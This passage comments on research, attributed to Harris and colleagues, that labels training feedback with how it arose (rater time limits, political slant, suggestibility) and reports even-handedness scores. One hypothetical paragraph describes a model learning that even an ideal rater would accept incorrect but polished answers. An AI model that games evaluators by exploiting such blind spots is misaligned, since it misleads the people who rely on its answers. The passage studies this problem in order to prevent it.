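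The rewards also used ground truth, since they depended on whether each sum was actually correct. And the researchers chose which version of the model to keep by testing them at a suggestibility of about 17%, outside the training range.

A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles, with or without a label naming the slant. When the researchers asked for unbiased writing, even-handedness was 64.8% with labels and 49.8% without. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop from the slanted training. An AI judge gave these scores, which measure balance rather than truth.

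None of these experiments trained a model's confidence on human verdicts, but a developer could try this and record how each rater worked, including the time spent. Suppose raters accept 60% of incorrect polished answers after three minutes, 45% after ten and 38% after an hour. The developer then asks the model for the probability that a perfect rater would accept an answer. Two models could both fit the recorded verdicts but make different predictions for incorrect polished answers. One might extend the downward trend to zero, as intended, while the other might stop at 35%, as if even the best rater would accept some of them.

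Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not take descriptions of imaginary evaluators at face value. They argue that describing how feedback arose is still easier than giving perfect feedback. That seems right for time limits and access to tools, which a developer can record, but it is less convincing for shared misconceptions, because a developer who shares them won't know to mention them.
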